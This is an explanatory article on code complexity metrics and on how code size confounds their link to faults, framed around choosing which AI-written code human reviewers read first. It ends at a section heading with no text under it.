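# Code size, complexity metrics and the correctness of AI-written code: what defect prediction offers for choosing what humans review

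## What complexity metrics measure and what counts as incorrect code

Complexity metrics measure how intricate a piece of source code is. A tool computes them from the text of the code, without running it. The best known, both from the 1970s, are Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the decisions in a function, and Maurice Halstead's metrics, which start from counts of its symbols. Programmers use complexity metrics to limit how complicated a function may become. For decades, researchers have also tried them as predictors of where a program's mistakes are.

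That second use has become more urgent now that language models write so much code. A model can easily produce more code than the people responsible for it can read, and those people would like an easily computed number for deciding what to read first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its March 2026 announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that code review had become a bottleneck. Many pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project's code) there got only a skim.

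*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and a human took part in the review of only about 16%. People may have read some of the others without leaving a record. Human-written pull requests are often unreviewed too. In projects that had both kinds, 35% of the humans' pull requests and 29% of the agents' went without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that receive pull requests from agents and found that the share merging all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

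A complexity metric is an obvious candidate for deciding which code humans review first, because it takes almost no computation and needs no tests. Whether it works well depends on exactly what it counts and on the definition of incorrect code.

### Size

The simplest metric is size, normally the number of lines that are neither blank nor comments, abbreviated as LOC, SLOC or NLOC. The count depends partly on layout. For example, `if (x > 0) { y = 1; }` takes up one line as written, but three if the assignment and the closing brace have their own lines. Some tools therefore count statements, which gives two in either layout but requires a definition of a statement for each programming language.

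The unit of code being measured also matters. Most research on AI-written code measures single functions, while older work on faults often measured whole files or modules. Reviewers on GitHub usually review pull requests, whose size is the number of lines changed. A short pull request can alter a very long function.

### Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth

McCabe's *A Complexity Measure* (1976) proposed cyclomatic complexity as a replacement for limits on module length. Firms at the time tried to keep modules manageable by capping their length, for instance at 50 lines (IBM) or two pages (TRW). McCabe objected that a 50-line program could consist of 25 consecutive IF-THEN statements. Such a program has 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible paths, and nobody would test more than a small fraction of them. He wanted to identify modules that would be hard to test or maintain, which are not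 necessarily incorrect.

The calculation starts from a control-flow graph. Each node of the graph is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. With e edges, n nodes and p separate components, the cyclomatic complexity is

v = e − n + 2p

For a single function, p is 1. For example, two if-else statements in a row make a graph of 7 nodes and 8 edges, so v = 8 − 7 + 2 = 3.

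That code has four routes, but the metric is three because it counts only linearly independent routes, a set from which one can build all the others by addition and subtraction. If each route is written as a list of how often it uses each edge, the route that takes the "else" branch both times equals the sum of the two mixed routes minus the route that takes the "if" branch both times, so it is not independent of the other three. McCabe chose to count independent routes because the total number of routes can be infinite when the code contains a loop.

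Calculating v doesn't require drawing the graph. McCabe showed that for structured code, which has no jumps into or out of the middle of loops and decisions, v equals the number of decisions plus one. The program with 25 IF-THEN statements therefore scores 26. A condition that joins two tests with AND counts as two decisions, since it could be written as one IF inside another. A branch with N cases counts as N − 1 decisions. Later writers disputed some of these counting rules.

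Straight-line code has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, however long it is. McCabe therefore described his measure as independent of physical size, which is true of the definition, but in real programs longer functions tend to contain more decisions. A file's score is the sum of its functions' scores, so a file of thirty functions with no decisions scores 30, and the file's score partly reflects how many functions it has.

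McCabe's project limited a module's complexity to 10, an upper limit he called reasonable "but not magical". Programmers who exceeded it had to split the module or rewrite it, except where the excess came from one large case statement. His evidence that complexity was related to reliability was slight. A project team gave him 24 Fortran subroutines from a real-time graphics system, ten of which had complexities from 16 to 64. The team's ranking of the subroutines by reliability agreed closely with the ranking by complexity, but the sample was small, came from one system, and consisted of subroutines the team had picked because they were troublesome.

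Nesting depth, a related measure, is the largest number of decisions or loops that sit inside one another. Three IF statements in a row have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 and a depth of 1. If each sits inside the previous one, the complexity is still 4, but the depth rises to 3.

### Halstead's metrics

Halstead had a more ambitious goal in *Elements of Software Science* (1977). He looked for general relations among measurable properties of programs, somewhat as physics relates the pressure and volume of a gas, and wanted them to cover the mental work of programming too.

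Everything in his system comes from four counts. Operators are the symbols and keywords that do something, such as `+` or `=`. Operands are what they act on, such as variables and constants. Call the number of distinct operators n₁ and of distinct operands n₂, and the total number of occurrences N₁ and N₂. (These letters have nothing to do with the e and n in McCabe's formula.) Then:

- vocabulary: n = n₁ + n₂
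- length: N = N₁ + N₂
- volume: V = N log₂ n
- difficulty: D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)
- effort: E = D × V

Volume, V, is the number of bits needed to write the program in a simple binary code, since picking one symbol from a vocabulary of n takes log₂ n bits. Difficulty rises with the number of distinct operators and the average number of times each operand appears. Halstead interpreted effort as the number of elementary mental discriminations a programmer makes in writing the program. He divided effort by 18 discriminations per second to estimate writing time, choosing that rate because it fitted a sample of twelve machine-language programs. His estimate of the number of errors in a program is usually given as V / 3000.

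In the line `x = a + b * a`, the operators `=`, `+` and `*` each appear once, so n₁ = 3 and N₁ = 3. The operands are `x`, `a` and `b`, and `a` appears twice, so n₂ = 3 and N₂ = 4. That makes N = 7 and n = 6. If somebody pastes the same line in three times, the extra copies don't change the result, and a reader would understand them at a glance.

| | One line | Same line three times |
|---|---|---|
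| Lines | 1 | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 1 |
| Volume V | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| Difficulty D | 2 | 6 |
| Effort E | 36 | 326 |

The vocabulary stays the same while the total counts triple, so volume and difficulty each triple, and effort, their product, grows ninefold. In general, k copies multiply effort by k². Halstead's conversion gives a writing time of 2 seconds for the single line and 18 seconds for the three. Real code is seldom this repetitive, but the example shows that length alone can raise even difficulty, which sounds like a property of the logic. Cyclomatic complexity stays the same because no copy contains a decision.

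The counts depend on conventions. If the line is in C, it ends with a semicolon, and a tool that treats punctuation as an operator will count it. This raises the line's volume from 18.1 to 22.5 and its effort from 36 to about 60. IBM's *Halstead effort* describes a tool for COBOL and PL/I programs that counts distinct statement types as operators. Halstead scores from different tools are therefore comparable only if the tools count the same way, and no measurement standard requires them to.

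This is one of several complaints in *'Software Science' revisited* (Flater, 2018), a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Flater worked through the units of each metric and concluded that volume is a straightforward measure of size, so a correlation between volume and lines of code "should surprise no one". He found the effort metric much less plausible, because Halstead had taken counts of things in the code and relabelled them as counts of unobservable mental events. He also recalls that earlier reviewers judged the experiments that supposedly validated the system to be badly designed. Effort may still be a useful predictor of mistakes, but these criticisms remove the theoretical reason for expecting it to be one.

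### The Maintainability Index

Programming tools often combine these numbers into one. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced the Maintainability Index in 1992, and van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, describes how they arrived at it. Engineers rated the maintainability of a number of Hewlett-Packard systems, written in C and Pascal, on a scale from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister computed 40 metrics for the same systems and used regression to find the combination that best reproduced the ratings. Without its term for comments, the result is

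171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 v − 16.2 ln(lines of code)

where V is Halstead volume and v is cyclomatic complexity. A higher score means code that is supposedly easier to maintain. Microsoft's Visual Studio multiplies the result by 100/171 and replaces anything negative with 0. The reason, according to Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007), was that code near 0 was already clearly hard to maintain, so differences below that were of no use.

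The formula subtracts all three terms, so a shorter function scores higher unless another term increases. On the Visual Studio scale, the single line in the example scores about 91 and the three copies about 77. Visual Studio rates any score of 20 or more as highly maintainable. A score of 20 is about 34 on the original scale, where the 1994 version of the index set its thresholds at 65 and 85. The older formula also gave credit for comments, so the comparison is rough, but the newer threshold is clearly much more lenient. Van Deursen could find no justification for it and advised developers to look at lines of code instead.

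### Faults, analyser findings and test failures

Studies that relate these metrics to "defects" or "correctness" do not all measure the same outcome. Older studies usually count recorded faults, which are mistakes that someone found in the code and entered in a bug database. These are real mistakes that mattered enough to record. But the record is incomplete, since a fault in code that nobody runs may never be found. It also takes time to build up, so code that a model has just written has no fault history.

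Much of the work on AI-written code uses warnings from static-analysis tools instead. These tools check code against a list of rules, without running it, and give a warning wherever a rule applies. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, had three AI models write each function again from its description, and ran static-analysis tools on all the versions. They also computed the metrics above, along with naturalness, which is how predictable the code is to a statistical language model.

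Improta and colleagues call the warnings defects. They discarded the rules about formatting, naming and documentation, but many of the remaining warnings still do not point to mistakes. Of the 429,247 warnings on the human-written Python, 202,259 came from a single rule against using class members whose names begin with an underscore, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. Some rules also limit complexity itself. Two of these in the Java analyser PMD, CyclomaticComplexity and CognitiveComplexity, produced about one in seven of the warnings on human-written Java, so a correlation between complexity and warnings is partly true by construction.

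The remaining outcome is test failure. A benchmark such as HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, has tests for each task, and a model's solution fails if it does not pass all of them. The share of tasks that a model passes on its first attempt is its pass@1. Test failures are the most direct evidence that code does the wrong thing, and they are available immediately. But tests can miss errors. When researchers added more tests to HumanEval, they found that the original ones had let incorrect solutions through.

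Code can easily do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. If a Python function `area(width, height, unit)` returns `width * height`, the Python analyser Pylint will report `unit` as an unused argument, yet the function passes every test that checks only the number. If `unit` is removed and the multiplication is changed to an addition, the warning disappears but almost any test fails. A function that averages a list by dividing its sum by its length can pass its tests and draw no warning, yet lead to a recorded fault months later, when someone gives it an empty list.

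Unused arguments occur often in practice. In 285,249 Python tasks, Improta and colleagues counted about 27,000 unused-argument warnings in the human code, 33,000 in ChatGPT's, 112,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 in Qwen2.5-Coder's. The prompts supplied the first line of each function, so the models were failing to use arguments they had been given. The analyser gives the same warning whether a function ignores `unit`, which may do no harm, or an argument called `timeout`, which probably means it has left out behaviour that other code relies on.

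### Correlation, regression, accuracy and AUC

Studies of metrics and mistakes use correlation, among other statistical tools. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. Some versions compare the values themselves. Others compare only their ranks, which suits code better because a few very large functions can dominate a correlation based on values. A correlation between complexity and faults does not show that complexity causes faults.

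Logistic regression models yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a function fails its tests. It estimates how the odds of failure change with each predictor while the others stay fixed. If the model includes both size and complexity, the estimate for complexity describes how the odds change with complexity among functions of equal size. But when size and complexity are very strongly correlated, there is little data for separating their effects.

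Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and it can be high even for a useless predictor. If 90% of functions pass their tests, always predicting a pass is right 90% of the time, so 90% is the majority baseline that a predictor has to beat. AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false ones, avoids this problem. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad function gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

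Suppose five functions have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 lines, and only the 40-line one is wrong. If length is the risk score, the wrong function ranks above three of the four correct ones, so the AUC is 0.75. Flagging every function over 35 lines gives four correct predictions out of five, an accuracy of 80%, the same as flagging nothing. A reviewer who reads from the longest function to the shortest finds the mistake in the second one, after reading 100 of the 160 lines.

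## How code length can make complexity look like a cause of faults

Many studies of human-written software have found more faults in code with high complexity scores. The usual explanation is that intricate code is mentally harder to write, test and change, so people make more mistakes. But high scores could go with faults even if intricacy did no harm, because intricate code also tends to be long, and long code has more places where a mistake can be.

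El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) set out this argument in detail in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* and complained that almost all earlier tests of such metrics had ignored size. They were writing about classes, the units of object-oriented software, each of which combines data with the functions that work on it (called methods). The argument applies equally to single functions and whole files.

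### The confounding argument

The argument has two premises:

- Longer code tends to score higher on the metric.
- Longer code tends to contain more faults.

If both are true, the metric and the number of faults will rise together even if the structure of the code has no effect on mistakes.

El Emam and colleagues took their terms from epidemiology. An exposure is the supposed cause that a study investigates, such as a chemical in a workplace. A confounder is another variable that influences the outcome and is associated with the exposure, so it distorts the apparent link between exposure and outcome. For example, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often because they are more likely to smoke. Carrying matches is the exposure, and smoking is the confounder. In a study of code metrics, a high score is the exposure, a fault is the outcome, and code size is the suspected confounder.

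El Emam and colleagues illustrated the problem with 220 invented classes. Half have high coupling, meaning they depend on many other classes.

| | Faulty | Not faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, high coupling | 91 | 19 | 83% |
| All classes, low coupling | 19 | 91 | 17% |
| Large classes, high coupling | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Large classes, low coupling | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Small classes, high coupling | 1 | 10 | 9% |
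| Small classes, low coupling | 9 | 90 | 9% |

In the first two rows, high coupling appears to make faults more likely. The odds of a fault are 91 to 19 with high coupling and 19 to 91 with low coupling, so the odds ratio is 22.9. But coupling makes no difference among large classes alone or small classes alone, where the odds ratio is exactly 1. The whole apparent effect arises because 99 of the 110 high-coupling classes are large, compared with 11 of the 110 low-coupling ones.

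Few people dispute that longer code contains more faults. If every line had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 10-line function would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a 100-line function about 9.5%. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) cites two earlier studies of real object-oriented programs in which size had rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.53 with the number of defects or errors. The paper also reports finding no threshold size in three commercial systems beyond which the risk of faults suddenly increased.

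The 1999 paper also lists 18 coupling metrics that Briand and colleagues had tested on C++ programs. The metrics most strongly linked to faults were generally those most strongly linked to size, as one would expect if size were responsible. But even the highest of those correlations with size was only 0.43, and the weaker the correlation, the less of a metric's link to faults size can explain. Coupling could therefore still have a substantial effect of its own.

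### How closely complexity follows length

Cyclomatic complexity isn't defined in terms of length, but programmers usually put each decision on its own line, followed by the lines it controls, so more decisions mean more lines. In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988), Shepperd concluded that for a large class of software the metric was no more than a proxy for lines of code, which often outperformed it.

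Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues ran the largest test of the relation in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*. They first collected 33 earlier studies, most of which reported an R² above 0.5. R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. For single functions and untransformed data, the earlier R² values ranged from 0.51 to 0.96. Many readers had concluded that there was no point in measuring both complexity and length.

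Landman and colleagues then measured 17.6 million Java methods from about 13,000 open-source projects and 6.3 million C functions from the packages of Gentoo, a Linux distribution. The relation was much weaker than most earlier studies had reported. Its strength also depended heavily on how they handled the data, as the R² values show:

| | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions | 0.40 | 0.44 |
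| Single functions, logarithms of both | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Whole files | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Function bodies added up within each file | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Function bodies added up, logarithms of both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An R² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of 0.63, and an R² of 0.90 to one of 0.95. The same code can therefore support either the claim that complexity is moderately related to length or the claim that the two are almost interchangeable.

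Adding functions together strengthens the relation between code length and complexity, because a file with more functions has both more lines and a higher total complexity. Landman and colleagues concluded that total complexity measures the size of a system more than the intricacy of its code. Whole C files are an exception, with an R² of only 0.39, because they contain varying amounts of code outside functions, such as declarations and macros, which adds lines without adding decisions.

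Grouping code by size can inflate the correlation between length and complexity even more. In a 1984 study described by Landman and colleagues, Basili and Perricone found no correlation between the two across 517 segments of Fortran. When they sorted the segments into five groups by size and compared the group averages, R² was 0.94, because averaging had removed nearly all the variation between segments of similar length.

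Taking logarithms matters because the data are skewed. Half of the Java methods had three lines or fewer, and 65% had no decisions, while the longest had 33,850 lines. When Landman and colleagues left out the longest 0.1% of Java methods, those over 230 lines, R² rose from 0.40 to 0.59. Logarithms and ranks also reduce the influence of very long functions, and the rank correlations were 0.80 for Java and 0.83 for C.

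These choices explain part of the disagreement with a 2009 study by Graylin Jay and colleagues, who reported a stable linear relation in about 2,200 projects from the hosting site SourceForge. According to Landman and colleagues, that study compared whole files and used logarithms, which gave R² values of 0.78 for Java, 0.83 for C and 0.73 for C++. A further method using medians raised them to 0.87, 0.93 and 0.97. Landman and colleagues objected that taking medians suppresses random measurement errors. Line counts have no such errors, so the medians were hiding real differences between programs.

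The disputed rule of counting AND and OR as decisions made little difference. Leaving these operators out changed the R² from 0.40 to 0.41 for Java and did not change it for C.

The relation between length and complexity is weakest in long functions. The rank correlation was 0.50 among the longest 10% of Java methods (at least 20 lines) and 0.33 among the longest 1% (at least 77 lines). Some decline is normal when looking at only part of a variable's range. But complexity also varied more widely as length increased. Very short methods can't differ much in complexity, while a Java method of 100 lines could, apart from rare exceptions, have any complexity from 1 to 40.

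Landman and colleagues concluded that cyclomatic complexity is not redundant for single functions. The confounding argument still holds, because it requires only a positive relation between the metric and size. A correlation of 0.63 is enough to create a false link between complexity and faults or to exaggerate a real one. But their result does mean that size need not explain the whole link.

Other metrics vary in how much they overlap with size. In 174 C++ classes, El Emam and colleagues found that the rank correlation with lines of code was 0.88 for the sum of a class's cyclomatic complexities, 0.46 for a measure of coupling, and 0.10 for depth of inheritance (the number of levels of parent classes above a class). Flater pointed out that Halstead's volume is itself a measure of size.

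### Partial correlation

A partial correlation is the usual way to calculate how much of a link remains after removing the part associated with a third variable. It needs three ordinary correlations: between the metric and faults (r_MF), between the metric and size (r_MS), and between size and faults (r_SF). The correlation between metric and faults, adjusted for size, is

r_MF·S = (r_MF − r_MS × r_SF) / √((1 − r_MS²)(1 − r_SF²))

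If the metric were linked to faults only through size, the correlation between metric and faults would be r_MS × r_SF. The numerator subtracts this product from the observed correlation. The denominator rescales the difference, because removing size leaves less variation in both the metric and the faults.

Suppose that a metric has a correlation of 0.50 with faults and size has one of 0.55. These are invented values, but they are realistic. If the metric and size have a correlation of 0.85, size alone would produce 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.4675. The adjusted correlation is

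(0.50 − 0.4675) / √(0.2775 × 0.6975) = 0.0325 / 0.440 ≈ 0.07

Adjusting for size leaves almost no correlation between the metric and faults. If the metric's correlation with size were only 0.60, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.33 between the metric and faults, and the adjusted correlation would be 0.17 / 0.668 ≈ 0.25. The observed correlation between the metric and faults is the same in both cases, so nobody could use it to tell which case applies.

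| Metric–size correlation | Metric–fault correlation from size alone | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | −0.09 |

The values in the left-hand column cover roughly the range that Landman and colleagues found, from single functions with raw counts to file totals with logarithms. In a real study, the correlations with faults would also change with the method, so the table can't be read as results for the same program. It does show why a researcher who measures files is more likely than one who measures functions to find that complexity has no separate effect.

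The adjusted correlation is also unreliable when the metric and size are strongly correlated. If that correlation is 0.85, a change in the observed metric–fault correlation from 0.50 to 0.53 would double the adjusted figure to 0.14. Sampling error that large is common in studies of a few hundred classes, so a small negative value, as in the last row, is weak evidence that complex code is safer than simple code of the same length.

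### Other ways to hold size fixed

El Emam and colleagues used logistic regression with size as an additional predictor, or covariate. They fitted two models:

log odds of a fault = β₀ + β₁ × metric

log odds of a fault = β₀ + β₁ × metric + β₂ × size

If β₁ is large in the first model and shrinks towards zero in the second, size probably accounted for much of the apparent effect. Regression can control for several confounders at once. Like partial correlation, it has trouble when the metric and size are nearly identical, so El Emam and colleagues also calculated a diagnostic number to detect unstable estimates.

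They warned against ignoring size just because its link to faults is not statistically significant. In a small sample, a real difference in size between faulty and sound classes can easily fail to reach significance. Before leaving size out, the researcher has to show that the two groups do not differ in size.

*A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics* (El Emam, 2000) recommends fitting the model once with raw values and once with their logarithms, then comparing the results, because most metrics are counts with a few very high values. It also recommends trying an interaction term, the product of the metric and size, because complexity may matter more in long code than in short code, and a single β₁ would average out that difference.

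None of this helps if lines of code measure size badly. Two functions of 20 lines can contain very different amounts of code if one has short statements and the other has long formulas. Halstead's volume reflects this difference, so it might predict faults better than lines do. In a regression that includes both, volume would appear to have an effect beyond size, even if it is only a better measure of size. Cyclomatic complexity can appear to have such an effect for the same reason. Landman and colleagues noticed that functions with many AND and OR operators sometimes had very long lines.

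Matching avoids assumptions about the shape of the relation. For each faulty function, the researcher finds a sound function of the same length and checks whether the faulty one tends to have the higher complexity. Medical researchers often match patients with healthy people of the same age and sex for this reason. But a very long faulty function may have no match and drop out of the study, even though complexity varies most among long functions. Matching within wider size bands keeps more functions, but a band from 50 to 200 lines still contains large differences in length.

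It is also possible to replace the metric with its residual, the difference between a function's actual score and the score one would expect from its length. Everything then depends on the expected score. Landman and colleagues fitted both a straight line and a curve to the Java methods:

complexity = 0.92 + 0.15 × lines

complexity = 10^(−0.28) × lines^0.65

For a method of 100 lines, the straight line predicts a complexity of 15.9 and the curve predicts 10.5, so a method of that length with a complexity of 12 is simpler than the line predicts but more complex than the curve predicts. If the formula has the wrong shape, the residual still contains some information about length, and a partial correlation based on raw values has the same weakness. Shape of Code's *Halstead & McCabe metrics* (2023), a post on a blog about evidence in software engineering, describes researchers who assumed a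 linear relation when they adjusted both families of metrics for lines of code. To their surprise, the adjusted metrics still correlated highly with lines. The correlation disappeared when the blogger used a non-linear adjustment.

### Why dividing by lines can create a false link

Long functions may have more faults because they have more lines. Controlling for this by comparing faults per line, usually called fault density, creates a correlation by arithmetic, because length then appears on both sides of the comparison.

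Suppose three functions have 10, 50 and 100 lines, and each contains one fault, so length is unrelated to the number of faults. But the fault densities are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 per line, which makes short functions look the most dangerous. Any metric that rises with length will then seem to be associated with fewer faults.

El Emam and colleagues quote a formula by Chayes for the size of this effect. If the number of faults F and the size S are unrelated, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the correlation between F/S and S is approximately

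−μ_F σ_S / √(μ_F² σ_S² + μ_S² σ_F²)

When faults and size vary by the same proportion of their means, the correlation between fault density and size is −1/√2, or about −0.71. A researcher could publish that as strong evidence that larger modules are better, even though faults and size are unrelated.

Several studies plotted fault density (faults divided by code size) against size, found a U-shaped curve, and reported the length at which programs have the fewest faults. The recommended lengths included 225 lines for Ada and 877 for Jovial, a language used in military systems. If these studies were right, splitting a program into small pieces would add faults. El Emam and colleagues showed the flaw by applying the same division to medical data. Deaths from lung cancer rise steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked, but dividing the death rate by the number of packs per day produces a U-shaped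 curve, with an apparent optimum at about three quarters of a pack. The same division applied to data on uranium miners makes low exposure look more harmful than high exposure.

El Emam and colleagues also cite a simulation by Rosenberg in which density always had a negative correlation with size. This does not hold in general, because density is constant if faults are exactly proportional to lines. El Emam and colleagues mention this case themselves, since someone who looks only at density would conclude that size is irrelevant, even though doubling the length doubles the number of faults.

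Dividing the complexity metric by lines as well makes the problem worse. If each of the three functions above has a complexity of 5, their complexities per line are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and their faults per line are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01. All three functions have the same complexity and the same number of faults, so the correlation of 1 between these two sets of numbers comes entirely from dividing both by lines.

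Another problem with complexity per line is that it falls as methods get longer, even though total complexity rises. Under Landman and colleagues' curve for Java, a typical 10-line method has 0.23 points of complexity per line and a typical 100-line method has 0.10. El Emam therefore recommended keeping the number of faults as the outcome and entering size as a separate predictor. Fault density is still suitable for describing a program, and it matters to a reviewer who has time for only a certain number of lines.

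### Evanco's objection

All these controls try to remove the effect of size, which is right only if size is a confounder. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, argued that it is not. A confounder has to precede the exposure causally, and he pointed out that many object-oriented metrics can be measured before size can. For example, a designer can often tell from a diagram which classes will depend on one another before any code is written. Evanco also argued that a model with both size and the metrics as predictors may be misspecified and internally inconsistent.

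If size does not come first, it could be a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. For example, a programmer who has to make a function accept dates in twelve formats might add a branch for each one. The branches add lines, and some of those lines contain mistakes. The branching led to the faults by making the function longer. Holding size fixed would remove this effect from the results, and a study could wrongly conclude that branching is harmless.

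Alternatively, size and complexity could both result from the design. A function that must accept twelve formats, for example, needs many branches and many lines, and it also gives the programmer more chances to misunderstand what is wanted. Size would then be a rough indicator of how much the function has to do. Adjusting for size would remove only some of the requirement's influence, so complexity could still correlate with faults without causing any. Task difficulty raises the same issue for AI-written code.

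El Emam's side has a good answer to the point about timing. A designer who gives a class many responsibilities has largely decided that it will be big before anyone can count its lines. Size can also be measured early. Zhou, Leung and Xu (2009), in *Examining the Potentially Confounding Effect of Class Size*, used three size measures, two of which can be taken from a high-level design. They studied how likely classes were to change in Eclipse, a large Java programming tool, and found a confounding effect with all three measures. For many metrics, size accounted for the whole association with change or reversed its direction. The study does not bear directly on faults.

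However, measuring early doesn't settle the causal order. Designers choose the number of methods in a class and its links to other classes at about the same time, and either could influence the other. The problem is worse for cyclomatic complexity, because adding a decision usually adds a line. To make a function more complex without changing its length, a programmer would have to replace an ordinary line with a decision. A size-adjusted correlation describes that kind of difference, so it can't measure the total effect of adding a decision, which includes the effect of the extra lines.

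El Emam and colleagues could respond to the charge of wrong specification by pointing out that they tried logarithms and interaction terms and reached the same conclusions. Those checks address the shape of the relations but not the direction of cause. Data from a single snapshot of a program cannot settle the direction either, because the partial correlation is the same whether size is a confounder, a mediator or a joint consequence of the design. Choosing between these explanations requires knowledge of how people produce code.

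Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, accepted the mediator interpretation. They argued that earlier studies of "confounding" had in effect tested for mediation, and they repeated the test on 23 systems, repeatedly resampling the data. Of seven metrics, only a measure of coupling had an indirect effect through size in most of the systems, while results for the others varied from system to system. They also tested whether size was a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of a relation, again with mixed results. Their method can estimate how much of a metric's effect passes through size, but it assumes that the metric influences size and can't show that this is true. Even so, the variation between systems is a reason not to expect a single figure for how much size explains.

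Even if size is a mediator, complexity metrics may add little in practice. If branching leads to faults only because it makes code longer, a limit on length would be as effective as a limit on complexity, and reducing a function's complexity without shortening it would not prevent faults.

### Causes and predictions

El Emam and colleagues distinguish two uses of metrics. One is to write guidelines, such as McCabe's limit of 10. A guideline makes sense only if breaking it causes harm, since otherwise programmers would work to follow it for no benefit. Evanco's objection is serious for this use, because nobody can conclude from a size-adjusted correlation that complexity is harmless without knowing whether size is a confounder or a mediator.

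The other use is to find the code most likely to be faulty, and for that it doesn't matter whether complexity causes the faults. An insurer that knew nothing else about its customers could use who carries matches to predict who will get lung cancer, even though carrying matches doesn't cause the disease. If the insurer already knew how much each customer smoked, knowing who carries matches would add little. Similarly, a reviewer can easily measure the length of the code, so a complexity metric is worth adding only if length and complexity together predict faults better than length alone.

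The invented values from earlier show how much adding the metric to length might improve predictions. Length alone had a correlation of 0.55 with faults. If the metric's correlation with length is 0.85, the best weighted combination of the two has a correlation of 0.553 with faults, an improvement too small for a reviewer to notice. If the metric's correlation with length is only 0.60, the combination reaches 0.59. Both improvements would be statistically significant in a large enough sample, so researchers who want to know whether a metric is useful have to compare the accuracy of predictions with and without it, preferably on code that they did not use to fit the model.

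If considering complexity as well as length helps reviewers choose what to read, it most likely helps with long functions. Two Java methods of 100 lines can have complexities of 1 and 40, and a reviewer who goes by length alone has no reason to read either first.

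## What fault studies of human-written code found once size was held fixed

Researchers have mostly used classes in object-oriented programs to test whether metrics still predict faults once size is held fixed. Size explains most or all of the link between faults and a class's total cyclomatic complexity. It often explains less of the link between faults and metrics of how classes depend on one another, and in one program those metrics strongly predicted faults even among classes of the same size.

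### A C++ communications framework

El Emam and colleagues then tested their argument about confounding on real code, and published the test as a report in 1999 and as a journal article in 2001. They studied 174 classes, written by 14 programmers, from a C++ framework for communication software. Motorola had used the framework in its Iridium system, and Ericsson had used it in network monitoring.

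The outcome was whether a class contained a fault that had caused a failure in use. Users reported the failures, and the developers noted the reason for every change in version control, so the records showed which classes had been at fault. There were 192 faults in 70 of the classes. Counting only failures in use avoids a bias in counts from testing, since testers find more faults in the classes they test harder. But the study did not distinguish a class with one fault from a class with ten, or a trivial fault from one that brought down a network.

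Three of the ten metrics were zero for almost every class, so El Emam and colleagues dropped them. Depth of inheritance and the average number of inputs per method had no link with faults even before the adjustment for size. These are the other five, with their usual abbreviations:

- Summed cyclomatic complexity (WMC) adds up the cyclomatic complexities of a class's methods.
- Response set (RFC) is the number of methods in the class plus the number of other methods they call directly.
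- Methods added (NMA) is the number of methods a class has beyond those it inherits.
- Coupling (CBO) is the number of other classes that the class uses or that use it.
- Lack of cohesion (LCOM) is the number of pairs of methods that share no data minus the number of pairs that do, with negative results set to zero.

Each odds ratio in the table is the number that multiplies the odds of a fault when the metric rises by one standard deviation. Of the classes studied, 40% were faulty, which is odds of 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.74, for example, raises those odds to 1.17, or a risk of 54%.

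| Metric | Rank correlation with size | Odds ratio, size ignored | Odds ratio, size held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cyclomatic complexity | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response set | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

With size in the model, none of the five metrics had a statistically significant link with faults, while size was significant in all five models, with odds ratios from 1.86 to 2.80. El Emam and colleagues also considered whether weaker programmers might have written the larger or more complex classes. They knew the main developer of 159 classes, and allowing for differences between developers did not change the conclusions.

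However, a link can lose statistical significance without being zero. The p-value for summed cyclomatic complexity implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 1.9 for its adjusted odds ratio, which includes both 1 (no effect) and the unadjusted value of 1.74. The interval is wide because complexity and size were so closely correlated that 174 classes were too few to separate their effects well. Even for coupling, which overlapped much less with size, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 and includes the unadjusted 1.39. Size could therefore account for all of these links, but the study does not rule out moderate separate effects.

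The result for methods added is also less informative than it looks. The number of methods in a class is arguably a measure of size, so this comparison is mostly between two measures of size.

Size itself was a weak predictor here. In El Emam and colleagues' logistic regressions, a measure of fit resembling R² was at most 0.07 for any model containing size and one metric. Size and the metrics left most of the difference between faulty and sound classes unexplained.

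### A second program, where coupling kept its link

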